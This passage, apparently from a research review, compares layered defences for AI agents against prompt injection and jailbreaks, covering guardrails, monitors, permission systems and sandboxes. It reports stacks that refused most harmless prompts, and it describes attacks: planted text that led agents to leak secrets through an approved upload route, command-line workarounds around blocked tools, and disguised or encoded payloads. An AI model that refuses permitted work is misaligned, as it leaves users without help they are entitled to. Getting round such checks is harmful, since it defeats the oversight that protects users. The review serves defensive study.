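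No attack succeeded against CaMeL, MELON or the combination of Spotlighting and Progent, but agents completed far fewer tasks with each of these three than with the delimiters and tool filter. The result for Spotlighting and Progent is one of the few for a guardrail combined with a permission system. Chen and colleagues did not report results for Progent alone in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show what Spotlighting contributed.

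### How layers broke each other

With the four-defence stack in the table, the agent completed only 2 of 40 tasks (5 percent). The stack applied Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield (a model that checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's task) and CommandSans, in that order. With any one of these defences alone, the agent completed between 57.5 and 72.5 percent of tasks. Multiplying the four rates gives 20 percent, which is still four times the stack's rate, even though the multiplication counts the undefended agent's own failures four times. In the attacked runs, the agent never made a tool call that could change anything, so the zero attack success rate is little evidence of security.

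Three of the researchers compared the 38 failed tasks with runs that used fewer of the defences. They attributed 6 failures to a single defence and 30 to interactions between defences, and could not classify the other 2. The interactions fell into three groups.

Some defences removed information that a later step needed. In one task, the user wanted an exact sentence posted on Slack, but a paraphrasing defence changed the wording. In another run, TaskShield blocked a message to the largest channel because it had not received the membership lists that showed which channel was largest.

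Other defences changed more text than they should have. Spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID, so the file tool reported that no such file existed.

The third problem was the order of the layers. A user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. Spotlighting ran first and added an eight-character marker to each word, which lengthened the title from 7 characters to 23. CommandSans normally skips text shorter than eight characters, but it checked the longer title, treated "Help" as a command and deleted it. The agent then wrote only "me" in the second file. When the team reversed the order, CommandSans skipped the title and the agent copied it correctly in all four runs.

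Simple repairs improved the results of two stacks. In the four-defence stack, the team made the cleaning step keep a record of where each piece of text had come from. Completed tasks rose from 5.0 to 35.0 percent, which is less than half of what the undefended agent achieved, and still no attack succeeded. In the stack of delimiters, tool filter and CommandSans, the cleaner had been deleting the delimiters. Keeping them reduced attack success from 3.3 percent to zero.

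The team turned its findings into 11 rules and had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, apply them to six new pairs of defences. When not under attack, the repaired pairs completed every task, compared with 66.7 percent before repair and 85.4 percent when Codex had only the source code. The test used just eight tasks. No attack succeeded before or after the repairs, so the test shows that the rules restored utility but not that they improved security.

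The drop to 5.0 percent also depended on the model. With the same four defences, Qwen-Max completed 47.5 percent of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 50.0 percent, still well below the 62.5 and 67.5 percent for delimiters and the tool filter.

### Attacks written for the whole stack

Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for three particular stacks, knowing which defences each one used and in what order. They ran 100 attacks against each stack. The last column shows how often the same attack texts worked on an agent with no defence.

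| Stack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks | The same tailored texts, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters + tool filter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield + CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| The four-defence stack | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-defence stack was no more secure than the simple pair and had much lower utility. It stopped fewer than half of the attack texts that worked on an undefended agent. In 39 percent of these runs, the defended agent made tool calls that could change something, though it had made none under the fixed attacks.

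A determined attacker would probably succeed more than 8 percent of the time. The tailored texts were weak even without a defence, and the team's automated search allowed only five tries per task, compared with up to 800 in Nasr and colleagues' study. Even so, the search beat all three stacks, two of them on one of ten tasks and the third on one of eight. The texts it found often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details.

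### Seven safeguards for chat models

DefenseComposer measures how well a stack of defences works, but not whether the defences miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed investigated that question for seven safeguards against jailbreaks. One was a guard model, a separate classifier that judges both the request and the answer. The others were two probes that read the chat model's internal activations, two filters that look for unusual text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and takes a vote. They mainly attacked Vicuna 7B, an older open model, optimising prompts for 100 harmful requests against each safeguard separately.

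Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the researchers repeated the same attack on the model with no safeguard, the successes of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. None of the pairs was clearly more correlated than that, so these correlations don't by themselves show shared blind spots. Much of the agreement arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and controlling for this removed 71 percent of the correlation.

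Many of the safeguards also did very little, and two safeguards that never block anything will always fail together. Five of the seven left attack success within the range of uncertainty for the undefended model, which answered 74 percent of the harmful requests.

Stacking the weaker safeguards helped only slightly. The researchers attacked four pairs, and none let through fewer requests than its better member did alone. All six weaker safeguards together let through 57 percent of requests, compared with 65 percent for the best of them. When tested separately, all six had failed on the same 47 percent of requests, so a developer who tested each layer alone and combined the results would have overestimated the protection.

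Of the seven safeguards, only the guard model was strong. It reduced attack success to 3 percent, and adding the other six reduced it only to about 2 percent. But the guard's effectiveness depended on the attack. The first attack assembled prompts from a fixed set of sentences, which the guard usually flagged as an attempted jailbreak. A second attack used a language model to rewrite the requests so that they appeared harmless, and it got 19 percent of them past the guard with about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. Against every other safeguard, the second attack did worse than the first, as expected with fewer candidates.

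The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. Of these, 23 were prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, so those refusals came from how the safeguards interacted, as the failures in DefenseComposer did. On Llama 2, a more cautious model, none of the 300 attacks got past the full stack, but the stack refused all 100 harmless prompts. Llama 2 had refused half of them without any safeguard.

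The study tested single requests to old chat models, with no tools, permissions or sandbox. A network rule doesn't depend on how a request is worded, so it may share fewer failures with a guard model than another classifier would. That possibility is a good reason to combine the two kinds of defence, but the study did not test it.

### A monitor that checks tool calls

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) combines guardrails with a monitor that applies a fixed check to actions. The monitor permits only the tool calls and arguments that the user's task needs, and prevents confidential data from leaving. The guardrails were Spotlighting and a detector, which was the same language model instructed to classify text. Some of the results come from real models and others from a simulation, so the two need separate treatment.

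The real models were two small versions of Qwen2.5. They attempted 13 tasks under fixed attacks, with 156 attacked runs for each combination of defence and model. Each pair of figures gives attack success, then task completion when there was no attack.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 50% | 86% / 99% |
| Spotlighting + detector | 10% / 37% | 0% / 100% |
| Monitor | 1% / 71% | 8% / 99% |
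| All three | 0% / 44% | 0% / 100% |

The three defences together stopped every attack, but the test shows little about what combining them adds. On the larger model, the guardrails alone stopped every attack. On the smaller model, the monitor alone let through only 2 of 156 attacks and raised utility by blocking the model's own mistakes. Adding the guardrails to the monitor cut the share of tasks completed from 71 to 44 percent.

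The monitor worked even though the models proposed the attacker's tool call in 64 and 84 percent of the runs that used it. Every attack that succeeded belonged to one task, in which the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The low rates of successful attacks partly reflect the experiment's design, because the monitor permitted exactly the actions that the scoring counted as authorised.

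The simulation covers what the team did not test on real models, including an attacker who adapts over up to 25 attempts. Against this attacker, every set of guardrails eventually failed 100 percent of the time, while the monitor failed 8 percent of the time, with or without guardrails. Adding the guardrails did help against a single attempt, reducing attack success from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent.

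This matches the usual argument for constraints, but Aljumaily and colleagues built part of it into their simulation by assuming that guardrails weaken with every attempt. Their measurements do not support that assumption. From the real runs, they calculated that ten attempts with fixed attacks would get past Spotlighting and the detector 38 percent of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. An attacker who adapted to the detector might do better, but nobody tested that.

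The simulation also included human reviewers who grow tired. Without a monitor, a fully hijacked agent could keep asking until a reviewer approved a severe action, and it always succeeded. Limiting the agent to one request per task reduced its success rate to 17 percent. Such a limit is easy to add, though the exact figure depends on the simulated reviewers.

### Which layer stopped the attack

A single attack success rate doesn't show which layer did the work. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded the traffic between agents and their models to find out. The tests covered three agent programs, Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each connected to five Chinese models. The attacks came from another agent with a valid login, and exploited the receiving agent's trust in tasks from its peers. These were the outcomes of 900 runs:

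| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused | 50.1% |
| The model started, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The agent program's controls blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

The controls stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that the model had carried out in full. They often covered one route to an action and left another open. When Hermes blocked its file tool from writing to a protected location, the model sometimes wrote there through the command line instead. Controls that cover every route can stop an attack completely. In all 20 runs of one attack, the model behind OpenClaw complied and the controls blocked the attack.

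These shares can't be used to calculate *r*. The controls were never tested on the attacks that the model refused, so nobody knows how many of those attacks the controls would have caught.

Han also found that a text label could make attacks much less successful. Hermes adds a label warning its model that messages from other agents are untrusted. With one model and one attack, none of 20 attempts succeeded with this warning, but 60 percent did after Han replaced it with neutral wording. Similar warnings reduced the success rate from 95 percent to zero for tools and from 35 percent to zero for stored memories. This is a strong result for such a simple guardrail. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and none tried to make the model disregard the warning.

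*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that four layers of defence reduced attack success from 31.2 to 4.2 percent in a system of six cooperating agents. The layers were signed messages between agents, cleaning of inputs and outputs, a restricted set of tools for each agent, and detection of unusual messages. The presentation also reports a benefit for each layer, such as a 91 percent reduction in attacks passed between agents, but these figures refer to different kinds of attack and cannot be multiplied to estimate a combined effect. It does not report the number of runs or how well the agents still did their tasks. Adaptive attackers beat single defences more than 85 percent of the time, and there is no matching figure for the four layers together, so the fall to 4.2 percent is encouraging but weak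 evidence about a determined attacker.

Where a layer sits can matter as much as how many layers there are. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tested its components separately on ASB. Attacks succeeded 15.0 percent of the time against a guard that inspected individual inputs, tool calls and results, and 36.6 percent of the time against a model that applied broader rules about tasks and roles.

### A guard and a sandbox with an exit

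*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) came closest to separating the effects of a guard and a sandbox. It tested a coding agent with neither defence, with each alone, and with both. Some tasks required the agent to upload a status report to an approved service. In the attacks on this step, planted text made the agent include a secret in the upload.

The guard in the main tests was a set of fixed rules on tool calls, so it was a constraint rather than a guardrail. It checked each request's destination but not its contents. The sandbox had no network access. When the researchers combined the guard with the sandbox, they added a mediator outside the sandbox to send the requests that the guard had approved.

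With the sandbox alone, none of the 50 attacked runs caused harm, but the agent could not upload its reports. It completed 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set of tasks and 12 of 24 in the second. Adding the guard and mediator restored the uploads but also let the secrets out. The combination was less secure than the sandbox alone because the mediator gave the agent a route out that the sandbox did not control. The researchers describe the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". Anthropic's egress proxy had the same weakness when it allowed uploads to any account on an approved domain.

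It helped to have the mediator refuse any request that contained a whole line of the secret file. Every harmless task then succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through because they included only part of a line. In a small follow-up, the researchers instead specified exactly what the report should contain. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports because of their formatting. Once the check ignored formatting, it accepted both reports and still stopped both attacks, though this test had only four runs.

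Another follow-up of 80 runs replaced the rule-based guard with a scanner and a model acting as judge. The sandbox stopped the attacks this guard missed, but the mediator again let secrets out, this time in encoded form. Twelve of the 80 runs could not be scored because the judge failed. All of these tests used one local model and attacks written in advance.

There still appears to be no controlled test of a guardrail, a permission system and a sandbox, alone and together, under adaptive attack. Such a test would need eight set-ups, since each of the three defences can be on or off. The attacker would need to search afresh against each set-up, because texts that fail against one stack may still be far from the best attack on another. Researchers would also have to measure the harm that actually occurred, which MetaPI mostly does not do. To estimate *r*, they would have to replay each attack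 against every layer separately, including attacks that an earlier layer had stopped.
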